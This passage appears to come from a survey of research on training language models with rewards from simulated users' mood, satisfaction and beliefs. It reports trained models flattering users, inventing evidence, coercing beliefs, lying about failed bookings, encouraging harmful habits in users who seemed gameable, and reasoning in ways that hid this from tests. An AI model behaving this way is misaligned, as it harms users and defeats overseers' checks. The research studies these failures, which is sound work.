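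An easily pleased simulator may teach the assistant to flatter, but it also gives the higher benchmark score, even on the harder test. Developers who select simulators by that score will therefore tend to choose the more easily pleased one.

### Rewarding the final mood or each change

When a reward depends on mood, it also matters when the developer measures it. Ignoring the limits at 0 and 100, the final emotion score is the starting score plus all the changes along the way:

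e_T = e₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T.

If the reward is the user's final mood score, a rise in mood counts once, whenever it happens. If the reward is the sum of the scores after every turn, an early rise counts again in each later turn. Suppose a compliment raises the user's mood from 50 to 60 and nothing else affects it. In a five-turn conversation, the final score is 10 points higher whether the compliment comes in the first turn or the last. The sum is 50 points higher if the compliment comes first and 10 points higher if it comes last. Adding up the scores gives the assistant a much stronger reason to try to raise the user's mood early. Wang and colleagues describe the final score as the reward for the whole conversation, although they also mention using the current score for intermediate steps.

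Rewarding only the final mood doesn't entirely remove the advantage of an early compliment. The SAGE simulator receives its current emotion score before it scores the next reply, and its instructions associate high scores with positive reactions. If a cheerful simulated user is easier to please, the compliment also makes later gains in mood easier.

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in the simulator's instructions. Its simulated user has two scores from 0 to 100, one for anger or other negative emotion and one for trust, both updated after every reply. The instructions tell the simulated user not to accept apologies or solutions too quickly, to give less and less credit to repeated strategies, and to discount vague pleasantries while it is angry. A trusting user may soften only if the latest reply has earned it, and must not "coast on prior good turns". Most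 changes are limited to 8 points per turn, and large improvements normally require several good replies first.

The reward is also capped at 1. Each scenario specifies a starting value, a realistic success value and a failure value for both anger and trust. On each scale, reaching or passing the success value earns 1, staying at the start earns 0 and reaching the failure value earns −1, with proportional amounts in between. The final reward is the average of the two results. Suppose a customer's anger starts at 75, with success at 45 and failure at 95. Ending at 60 earns 0.5 on the anger scale, and ending at 85 earns −0.5. Ending at 45 or at 20 earns 1, so the assistant gains nothing by making the customer happier than the situation warrants.

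In the 2,222 scenarios, the assistant may have to comfort someone, build rapport with a stranger, repair trust after its own mistake, or keep to a boundary while the user pushes against it. In one boundary scenario, a customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, although the limit is 14 days. Before training, Qwen3-8B repeated the policy at every turn, and the customer ended with anger at 91 and trust at 8. After training, it asked what had gone wrong, then offered to log a request for a missing feature and to give a credit for the wasted time, and the customer ended with anger at 52 and trust at 58.

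This is clearly better customer service if the company really logs the request and pays the credit. But the reward depends only on the customer's anger and trust at the end of the conversation, so an empty promise would earn as much as a real one if the simulated customer believed it. The formula also has no separate term for whether the assistant kept to the boundary, so in principle the assistant could give in. There is little sign that this was an easy way to earn reward in training, though. The average score in the boundary scenarios rose only from −21.4 to +0.2, on a scale from −100 to 100, and after training it was the lowest of the four scenario types.

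### Dividing the credit for a change in mood

Zhu and colleagues also compared a reward for the final state alone with one that adds feedback on each turn. Their method keeps GRPO's shared credit for the final state but shifts some of it towards the replies after which anger fell or trust rose. The credit for the reply in turn t is

A_t = A_final + α(p_t − p̄),

where A_final is the shared credit, p_t is the average of the fall in anger and the rise in trust in that turn, divided by 100, and p̄ is the mean of p_t over the conversation. Zhu and colleagues set the weight α to 15. If a four-turn conversation has values of 0.06, 0.02, −0.02 and 0.02, the mean is 0.02. The first reply gets an extra 0.6, the third loses 0.6, and the other two keep the shared credit. The adjustments always add up to zero, so they don't change the credit for the conversation as a whole.

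The per-turn adjustment made a large difference to training. Qwen3-8B scored −22.4 on the benchmark before training, −4.9 after training with only the final reward, and +22.4 after training with the per-turn adjustment. It reached only +10.0 when Zhu and colleagues added the per-turn values without subtracting their mean.

The adjustment has mixed effects on the incentive to influence the user. An early compliment no longer gets an equal share of the credit for everything that follows, so the algorithm can more easily identify which replies helped. But a reply also loses credit if it upsets the user at first, even if it is the reason the conversation ends well. If the third reply in the example had contained an unwelcome truth that made the later progress possible, it would still have lost 0.6. Reward-to-go, one of the methods that Qian and colleagues tried, would have credited the reply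 with the later progress.

The improvement partly carried over to other simulated users. With a different language model playing the users, the trained 8B model scored +16.6. The drop from its score with the training simulator suggests some overfitting. It was larger in the comforting and rapport-building scenarios, perhaps because the two simulators weigh warmth differently. On SAGE, the model improved from 16.3 to 28.7, or about 12 points, compared with the 66 that Wang and colleagues gained by training on SAGE's own simulator. The two experiments used different models and training methods, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the suspicion that much of the larger gain came from training and testing on the same kind of user.

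To check the benchmark, human annotators played the user's role in 4,416 comparisons. In each one, they talked to two anonymous models side by side and chose the one that had handled the scenario better. Their ranking of 15 existing models agreed fairly well with the training simulator's (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means the same order). The agreement could be weaker for the models that Zhu and colleagues had trained on the simulator's scores, which the annotators didn't compare.

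### Comparing possible replies

A mood score can penalise an assistant for something it didn't cause. A traveller who has just missed a train may stay annoyed whatever the assistant writes. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a reward called the emotion advantage. The assistant in the paper finds trains, hotels and restaurants. At each turn it generates six replies to the same message, and a simulator predicts the user's next message and emotion after each one. A positive emotion scores +1, neutral 0 and negative −1. The reward compares each reply's score with the scores of the whole group, using the same formula as GRPO.

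The assistant is therefore rewarded for getting a better reaction than its alternative replies would have. A reply that leaves the traveller neutral earns about +2.2 if the other five replies annoy them, and about −2.2 if the other five please them. If all six get the same reaction, the algorithm discards the comparison. This part of the reward depends only on the reaction in the next message, so it gives no incentive to accept a worse reaction now for a better mood later.

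Even so, rewarding emotion alone made the assistant worse at its job. Feng and colleagues compared several versions of the same system, which measured errors as facts that a reply left out or made up relative to what the system had planned to say:

| Version | Tasks completed | Average user sentiment (−1 to 1) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Rewarded for emotion only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
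| Rewarded for task success only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Rewarded for both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

The emotion-only version had the happiest simulated users and completed the fewest tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that it could improve the simulated user's mood with replies that contained incomplete or invented information. With a different underlying model, the emotion reward raised task success slightly but again raised the error rate, so it may not always reduce task success. Adding a reward for completing the task removed most of the problem and also most of the gain in sentiment.

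Of the three groups discussed so far, only Feng and colleagues report real users' ratings of an assistant they had trained on mood. People recruited online completed assigned tasks and then rated how they felt on a five-point scale. The version trained on both rewards averaged 4.22, the same system without the emotion features 4.05, and an older emotion-aware system 3.86. Only the difference from the older system was statistically significant. The emotion-only version wasn't tested this way, so we don't know whether real people would have been equally pleased with invented train times. They might well have been, at least until they found out the times were wrong.

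### Simulated users who rate each reply

Satisfaction with an answer is a narrower target than mood and applies to every kind of assistant. Developers usually have an external judge estimate it, but *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trains simulators that report it themselves. Before each message, the simulated user produces a private thought about the assistant's last reply, a rating from 1 to 5, and notes on whether the reply followed the instructions and what to praise or criticise. The average rating over the conversation can then serve as a form of real-time reward.

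The real users in the training data, which came from WildChat, left no such ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed them from the conversation and from what each user typed next. Its instructions limited the private thoughts to things a user could notice, such as format, length or a missing part of the answer, and excluded factual checks that users can't realistically carry out. This makes the simulated users more realistic, but it also means a confident wrong answer can satisfy them as much as a correct one.

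In 909 conversations rated by the human participants, the smallest trained simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with the participants' ratings, compared with 0.24 for a role-playing simulator of the same size. With a correlation of 0.38, an assistant could still raise the simulated rating considerably without satisfying real users.

Naous and colleagues then trained a small assistant in three-turn conversations, taking the reward either from the simulated user's own ratings or from an external judge. They tested it on written tasks, each with a checklist of requirements:

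| Simulated user in training | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 28.8% |
| Role-playing | External judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned, without ratings | External judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with ratings | External judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned, with ratings | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

The simulated user's own ratings did about as well as the judge, since the differences between the two sources of reward were no larger than the variation between repeated tests. Using these ratings also cut the computation for training by more than half, because the developer no longer has to run a second, larger model after every turn. This reduction gives developers a practical reason to put θ back into the reward function.

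In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) chose the opposite design for an AI companion, taking the reward from separate models that score empathy and resemblance to human conversation. Because a reply that one person finds warm may seem intrusive to another, they generated the empathy model's training examples by first inferring each user's personality and preferences. The assistant earns a reward for empathy only if its reply beats a fixed reference reply. However, when the human-likeness model was trained without the conversation as input, the assistant produced replies that sounded human but didn't fit what the user had said.

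The checklist results show that training on simulated satisfaction can improve the content of an assistant's answers, but they provide less evidence about influence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, not real users, judged the final answers, and it judged single replies, so an assistant that had learned to put users in a generous mood would not have scored higher for it. Three turns also leave little time for such a strategy to increase the reward during training.

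## Rewards based on the simulated user's beliefs

A reward can also depend on what the simulated user comes to believe. Researchers use such rewards to train language models to persuade. The model in training argues for a claim or a proposal, a second language model plays the user, and the first earns reward when the simulated user's belief changes. These experiments show how much training can shift a simulated user's beliefs and which methods of persuasion the model learns. Because persuasion is the stated task in all of these experiments, they don't show whether an assistant with some other task would start persuading people unasked.

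### How to measure a belief

The crudest measure is binary. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) counts a success when the listener gives up a correct factual answer for the false one the persuader argued for. This measure gives a training algorithm little information because it misses arguments that weaken a belief without overturning it.

A finer measure is to ask the listener for a number. For example, a simulated juror could report the probability that the defendant is guilty after reading each message, and the reward would be the final probability minus the initial one. If the juror moves from 0.1 to 0.6, the reward is 0.5, regardless of what the persuader wrote.

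Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, measure the belief with a hidden query instead. After each of the listener's replies, they copy the conversation, add a yes/no question to the copy, and read off how probable the listener model considers each answer. Then they discard the copy, so neither side of the real conversation ever sees the question. The score for question k after turn t is

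sₜ,ₖ = p(yes) − p(no),

which lies between −1 and 1. There are three questions: whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before. The belief Bₜ is the average of the three scores, and the reward for a turn is half the change in it:

rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2.

In one test conversation, a laboratory manager wants a senior researcher to repeat an experiment before publishing it. After two turns the scores are −0.98, −1.00 and −0.96, which average −0.98. The persuader then proposes a concrete 30-day plan, and the scores become 0.99, −0.64 and 1.00, which average 0.45. The reward for that turn is half the increase in the average, which is half of 1.43, or about 0.72.

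Two of the three questions are about the persuader, and none is about whether a particular statement is true, so the score is closer to a measure of receptiveness than of belief in a claim.

### Receptive listeners who don't agree

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to persuade listeners played by a larger model, Qwen3-14B, in a simulation they call PersuArena. Each listener has a hidden reason to resist: a firm belief, a threatened sense of identity, a dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings. The listener is told to resist more if the persuader repeats an argument or pushes. The conversation ends when the listener accepts (+3), accepts on one condition (+1), rejects (−3), or leaves the matter open (−1). A judge adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the quality of the strategy. Changes in the listener's belief are also added to the reward, with a weight of 0.5.

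The outcomes in 120 new scenarios were as follows:

| Persuader | Accepts | Accepts on a condition | Undecided | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Rewarded for belief changes only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| Rewarded for outcome and strategy | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Rewarded for all three | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, not trained for the task | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |

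Adding the belief reward to the others helped a lot, partly because it lets GRPO distinguish between conversations in a group that all end the same way. But training on the belief reward alone produced listeners who were interested but didn't commit. Liu and colleagues found that messages spelling out who would do what, and by when, were associated with a 16-point higher chance of acceptance, yet scored worst on the belief reward. Open questions about the listener's concerns scored best on it but had no clear link with acceptance.

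Doubling the weight on belief changes reduced acceptance in new scenarios to 30.0% at best. The heavier weight had looked better during training, so a developer who saw only the training results would have chosen it.

Like a reward for the final mood, the belief reward counts a lasting rise only once, however long the conversation is. Liu and colleagues use reward-to-go for this part of the reward, so early moves still get credit for later gains. The trained model asked an open question in about 80% of its opening messages and moved on to plans and requests in the middle of the conversation. Its instructions advised it to ask before arguing, but nobody had scripted that order turn by turn.

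The trained persuader also worked on listeners played by models it had not trained with. On a subset of 60 scenarios, it won full acceptance from 52% of listeners played by its training partner, Qwen3-14B, 75% of those played by GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5. The best untrained persuader reached 23%, 38% and 28%, respectively. This is good evidence that the trained persuader had learned more than the quirks of Qwen3-14B. However, all three listener models followed the same written procedure for deciding when to accept, so the results don't show whether the persuader would work on listeners that decide differently. Liu and colleagues have not tested it on people.

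### What a rational listener would believe

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) takes its training objective from Bayesian persuasion, a theory in economics. In this theory, a sender chooses what information a listener will get but can't falsify it. The listener knows how the sender makes this choice and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

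The usual example is a prosecutor. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. If the prosecutor investigates every case fully, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. But the prosecutor can instead choose a weaker test that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. This test incriminates 60% of defendants. Half of those incriminated are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them, and the prosecutor gets twice as many convictions without lying.

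The judge's average belief, however, has not moved. It is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, exactly where it started. The theory requires this of every way of selecting the evidence:

E[belief afterwards] = belief beforehand.

Selective disclosure can change a rational listener's decision, but it can't raise their belief on average. A persuader rewarded for the change in belief would therefore get zero reward on average from such a listener, as long as the listener's starting belief matched the real frequencies. If training reliably produces large gains in belief, the listener must either be updating irrationally or have started with an inaccurate belief.

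Cheng and You use language models as listeners and reward a change in stance, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They trained a persuader with 3 billion parameters on about 2,700 claims from debate collections, with Llama-3.1-8B as the listener, and tested it on 475 claims. The gains over three rounds with GRPO were:

| Listener | Gain before training | Gain after training |
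|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.58 |

Training nearly doubled the gain with the original listener and helped somewhat with the other two. But the choice of listener mattered much more than training, since an untrained persuader moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved Llama. In a single round, the persuader gained almost nothing with Llama, whether or not it was trained, which fits the earlier point that some kinds of influence need several turns.

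Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 transcripts, and the reviewers found the listener's changes of stance reasonable in direction and size. The reviewers were judging whether the changes were plausible and were not being persuaded themselves.

### Training against several kinds of listener

If real listeners don't follow Bayes' rule, a developer may want to train against listeners who depart from it in realistic ways. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, do this with formulas from psychology and economics. One of them, Grether's model, puts exponents on the two parts of Bayes' rule:

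odds afterwards = (strength of evidence)^β × (odds beforehand)^α.

With α = β = 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose a juror starts with a 0.5 probability that the defendant is guilty, then hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty than if not. A Bayesian juror moves to 0.80. A juror with β = 2 overreacts and moves to 0.94. A conservative juror moves only halfway to the Bayesian answer, to 0.65. Other listeners in the study hold on to a conclusion they favour, or give extra weight to evidence that fits into a causal story.

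The cases come from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published trial records run from 1674 to 1913. The persuader is the prosecutor and presents the evidence over three rounds. GPT-5-mini plays the court, with instructions to follow one of the formulas. Cheng and colleagues trained three small models either against Bayesian listeners only or against a mixture, and tested both versions on a mixture. The numbers are average rises in the belief that the defendant is guilty, and 0.5 is the largest possible:

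| Persuader | Before training | Trained on Bayesian listeners | Trained on mixed listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.348 | 0.397 | 0.443 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.361 | 0.445 | 0.456 |

GPT-5-mini scored 0.406 as the persuader, so all three small models scored higher than it after mixed training. Cheng and colleagues then sampled listeners from formulas fitted to the verdicts of 446 real court sessions. In this test, mixed training helped Llama (0.440 with it, 0.257 without) and Qwen (0.344 with it, 0.204 without) much more, but Mistral did slightly worse with it (0.390) than without it (0.419). Training with varied listeners therefore usually, but not always, makes a persuader more robust. If developers diversify their simulated users for realism, any influence the assistant learns should usually become more robust too.

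After training on the "Bayesian" listeners, Mistral raised their belief in guilt by 0.500 on average, which left them certain. A court that allowed for the prosecutor's choice of what to stress would be unlikely to become certain every time. Telling a language model to follow Bayes' rule evidently doesn't give it the resistance to persuasion that the theory assumes.

### Invented evidence

None of the rewards so far checks whether the persuader's statements are true. Their truth is also hard to check after an open debate, because the persuader can bring in any fact. Checking is easier in the Old Bailey cases because each one comes with a fixed list of evidence. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used these cases to count a trained prosecutor's fabrications.

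They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 100 steps of GRPO. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction over three turns. With a stubborn juror, who started at 0.1, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. After training, the juror finished at about 0.96 on average with either model.

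The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutor also misrepresented real evidence more often, and more often simply pressed the juror to change its stated belief, which Wei and colleagues call belief coercion. In two tasks outside the training, persuading a buyer to view a house and persuading a patient to follow nutrition advice, the models invented substantially more claims than before, and the larger model's count more than doubled. *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that trained persuaders turned to fabricated citations.

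Training against a more sceptical juror made the smaller model more likely to use false information. It did so in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror, who started at 0.5, and in nearly all trials after training against the sceptical one. A juror who is harder to convince isn't necessarily better at checking claims, and if the real evidence isn't enough to move the juror, inventing evidence may be the easiest thing left to try.

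Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 conversations labelled for 42 tactics, adjusting for the strength of each case, the model and the instructions. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with a large rise in belief, but logical argument was also associated with one. These are correlations, but they suggest that the reward favoured any tactic that raised belief, whether or not it was honest, and that the algorithm reinforced the effective tactics that were easiest to find.

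Some of this probably wasn't lying. Wei and colleagues showed the models their own invented claims and asked whether each was an accurate fact about the case. Claims from late in training were easier to recognise as false, so the inventions had become more blatant. But the trained models had become worse at recognising any given invention, and worse still when asked in the middle of the trial. Some fabrications may therefore have come from confusion that happened to be rewarded. Yet models trained to detect fabrications almost perfectly still used about as many improper tactics as before. Penalising the tactics directly did reduce them, but also made the models less persuasive.

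One weakness of the experiment is that the same language model played the juror and labelled the tactics. If the model missed a subtle invention as the juror, it may well have missed it when labelling too, so the true count could be higher.

### True beliefs and sound arguments

Whether rewarding changes in belief is beneficial depends first on which belief the developer rewards. Wei and colleagues always rewarded conviction, regardless of the evidence. A developer of a tutoring assistant could instead reward an increase in the probability that the student answers correctly, which would make the truth of the new belief part of the objective.

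A simulated listener that readily changes its mind can be easy to correct, but also easy to mislead. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on difficult exam questions. The model answered 56% correctly at first, 94% after three turns of arguments for the right answers, and 27% after three turns of arguments for wrong answers.

Such a student is too easy for a tutor in training to convince. If the student accepts whatever the tutor argues for, a confident assertion or a bad argument for a true conclusion earns as much reward as a good explanation, because the reward depends only on whether the student's belief is true. Testing the student on a new problem of the same kind would help, because a student who has only taken the tutor's word for one answer can't apply it to the next.

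Another constructive use is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge so that people can supervise AI systems on questions they find hard to assess alone. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* describes the central premise of debate as the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is right, training both sides to persuade should favour the truth. The prosecutors above were never tested this way, because there was no defence lawyer to point out that a witness didn't exist.

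### Whether a changed answer is a belief

A more basic doubt is whether anything in these experiments counts as a change of belief. Wei and colleagues' stubborn juror believed in the defendant's guilt with probability 0.1 because its instructions gave it that number. The persuader shifted the position of a character the model was playing, and it's not obvious that the model itself had a view of the case.

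Changes in language models' answers also look unlike ordinary persuasion. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief*, found that 82.5% of the changes in one small model's answers came after the first persuasive message. Asking models how confident they were made them change their answers sooner. Kim and Cho, in *GOODLIAR*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent that writes deceptive texts to shift a model's answers about mathematical and philosophical truths. A model that changes its answer about arithmetic after reading a paragraph may simply be continuing the text it was given. Its weights haven't changed, so it will presumably give the old answer again in a new conversation.

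None of this changes the incentive in training, but it affects what the persuader learns. If a simulated juror's number rises because the persuader told the language model to raise it, then belief coercion is a trick that works on language models and might not work on a human juror. Invented evidence is more worrying, because people who can't check a claim may also believe it. Language models can shift human beliefs, as the research collected in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) shows, but we can't tell from this which of the tactics learned on simulated listeners would work on people.

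Hidden queries don't solve this problem either. In the conversation about repeating the experiment, Liu and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 try to persuade the same simulated researcher. All three scores had reached about +1 by the sixth turn, but the researcher spent four more turns promising to review the plan and never agreed to it.

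## Experiments in which manipulation emerged without being requested

Unlike the models that invented evidence in court, which had to win over the juror, an assistant that books tickets or talks to people about their problems isn't asked to persuade anyone. If it manipulates users anyway, that is probably because manipulation earned better ratings in training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on this possibility in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their main model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is small and old by current standards, but it had already gone through safety training and behaved well at the start, apart from some lapses when giving advice.

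### Training on simulated thumbs up and down

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks cost a developer nothing, and they measure satisfaction, which is good for business. But each click rates one conversation by itself, while standard RLHF learns from comparisons between replies to the same message. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a set of good examples and a set of bad ones. It makes replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. They ran it in a loop:

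1. The current model has 160 conversations, each with a different opening.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The ten conversations with the highest ratings count as thumbs-up, and the ten with the lowest count as thumbs-down.
4. KTO updates the model on these twenty conversations, and the loop starts again with the updated model.

The researchers scored each reply by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rating model gave to each, so scores could fall between whole numbers. If the model put half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the reply scored 7.5. They had found that language models were very bad at giving only an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as real users do.

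For two-turn conversations, the score is the average of both ratings, which makes it a form of real-time reward. Every reply in a selected conversation becomes a training example, so a good rating for the second reply also helps reinforce the first.

KTO has no special way of searching for new strategies and can only pick out the best of what the model writes. Williams and colleagues were surprised that harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Small differences between harmless replies, such as one being slightly more encouraging than another, were apparently enough to start the process.

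### Four kinds of conversation

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote about 128,000 different openings for the conversations. The assistant never saw the same opening twice in training, so it couldn't do well by memorising answers.

| Environment | Turns | What pleases the simulated user | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
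| Booking assistance | 2 | Not hearing about an error | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | 2 | Having tried something harmful and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

In therapy talk, the user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence and wants approval for carrying on. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was considering selling the pharmacy's medicine to buy more. The trained model called the plan clever, advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice, and told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

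In booking assistance, the assistant tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool always returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to give a bad rating when told about it. The trained model sometimes claimed that the booking had gone through. At other times it ignored the failure and asked for more details, or questioned whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

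In Action advice, simulated users are unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking or skipping their medication. After the assistant's first reply, another language model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the program uses that probability to decide the outcome at random. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings. The trained assistant greatly increased the share of users who went ahead, partly by not mentioning the negative consequences.

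Nobody asked the assistant to manipulate users, but the researchers' instructions for the simulated users led them to reward harmful replies. The experiment shows that a safety-trained model will learn to manipulate if its users reward it, which was far from obvious in advance. Because the researchers wrote those instructions, the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary users reward manipulation.

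The result also doesn't seem to depend on one model or one algorithm. Williams and colleagues found large increases in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, although they had tuned the training less for these models. An earlier version of the experiment, which fine-tuned the model on its best-rated conversations, gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

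### Harming only the users who reward it

In the first experiments, every user was gameable. This is especially unrealistic for therapy talk, since many people in therapy would value a hard truth more than approval. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable users with users who gave good ratings to good advice. The assistant saw notes about each user, supposedly from earlier conversations. The notes suggested that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

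Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the rest appropriate advice. When the researchers changed only the character traits in the notes, the model gave the opposite answer to the same message from the same user.

In the three-turn flattery example, exploiting a recognisable 2% of users adds only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the average return. Flattering everyone would lower the average if the other 98% rated the flattering reply 0.1 lower and stayed sober. The best policy is therefore to flatter only the 2%.

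KTO's selection of examples may help it find such a small gain. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that picking the best conversations from a large pool lets even a rare strategy into training if it scores well. In a pool of 160 users, 2% is about three users. If those three gave the highest ratings, they would supply three of the ten positive examples, making gameable users much more common among those examples than in the real population.

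A model can also learn which users to exploit from a cue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were gameable, and the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than with notes about gullibility. This may be because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful, so it tries fewer harmful replies at first.

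A spot check can also miss targeted harm. If 2% of users are gameable and an assistant harms all of them and nobody else, a tester who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has about a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

### What standard tests and private reasoning revealed

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests an answer. Another checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more if the user claims to like it. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences. Scores often did not change, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. Scores for the model trained with 2% gameable users were no different from before training.

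The harmful behaviour that the models learned in training carried over to new topics and sometimes to different environments. For example, a model trained only on action advice consistently lied about failed bookings. The tests probably missed the problem because they include no users like those the model had learned to exploit.

The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to reason privately before answering, which it had not done in training. One simulated user, three days off methamphetamine and exhausted at work, asked whether a small dose would get him through the week. When notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that the drug was the only way for him to keep his job and that it had to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". It recommended the dose. When the notes described him as open to other ways of coping, the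 model reasoned about the danger of relapse and argued against taking the drug.

The models' reasoning more often contained a sincere-sounding argument that the harmful advice was good for the user than an open plan to keep the user coming back. Williams and colleagues call this RL-induced motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who find elaborate reasons for what they already want to do. Training had rewarded only the final answers, yet the reasoning changed to fit them. Developers who read a model's reasoning to check for bad intentions may therefore find only concern for the user.

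I'd be wrong to read too much into the stated motives, however.

The prompt told the model to keep asking itself why it wanted each goal, because its reasoning was vague without this instruction. But a model pushed to give a deeper motive may invent one, and its written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer.

### How much depends on the conversation

These results are strong evidence about training on users' ratings, but much weaker evidence about training on whole conversations. The therapy-talk and political-question conversations end after one reply, so the assistant can't benefit from later turns. The lie in booking assistance may keep the user happy for a second turn, but it already earns a good rating in the first because the user believes it immediately.

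Only the action advice experiment was built like the flattery example, in which a change in the user raises the ratings of later replies. The first reply affects whether the user takes up smoking, and a user who has enjoyed smoking rates the second reply more highly. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because it assumes the harmful choice turns out well for the user in the short term.

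Earlier researchers had used "feedback tampering" for manipulating users into giving better ratings. Williams and colleagues preferred "feedback gaming" because tampering suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user's preferences or values, whereas in most of their conversations the assistant finds out what the user already rewards and supplies it.

In exploratory runs with conversations of up to ten steps, training was unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. The researchers attribute this to the training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. That is plausible, because KTO gives every reply in a conversation the same label, which makes it hard to learn which of ten replies mattered. But longer conversations may also have added little because the tactics that brought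 the most reward in these environments already worked in the first reply, and the runs don't show which explanation is right.

A second turn did help the assistant tell which users were gameable. In one follow-up experiment, the researchers removed the notes about the user and made the two kinds of users hard to tell apart from their first message. The assistant struggled to distinguish them in one turn but had no trouble in two. In another, both kinds of users started with identical messages, so the assistant could learn who was gameable only from their response to its first reply. After training, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. A longer conversation therefore gives the assistant time to learn about the user as well as to change them, and learning about them may well be the easier skill.

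Williams and colleagues answer the objection that real users rarely behave like the simulated ones by arguing that a small gameable minority, 2% of users, is enough. This is a good reply, because it is hard to believe that fewer than 2% of people would ever reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear. Booking assistance doesn't even require a gameable minority, because no user can see a hidden tool call. But the 2% result comes from one-turn conversations, so it isn't evidence about longer ones. It also requires the gameable users to be recognisable, and training to include enough of them. The researchers tried mixing in safety data and filtering out harmful conversations, but these measures only partly helped.

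### Messages that compete for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar side effect in models trained to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, each chose the one they preferred. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each simulated person thought of the messages.

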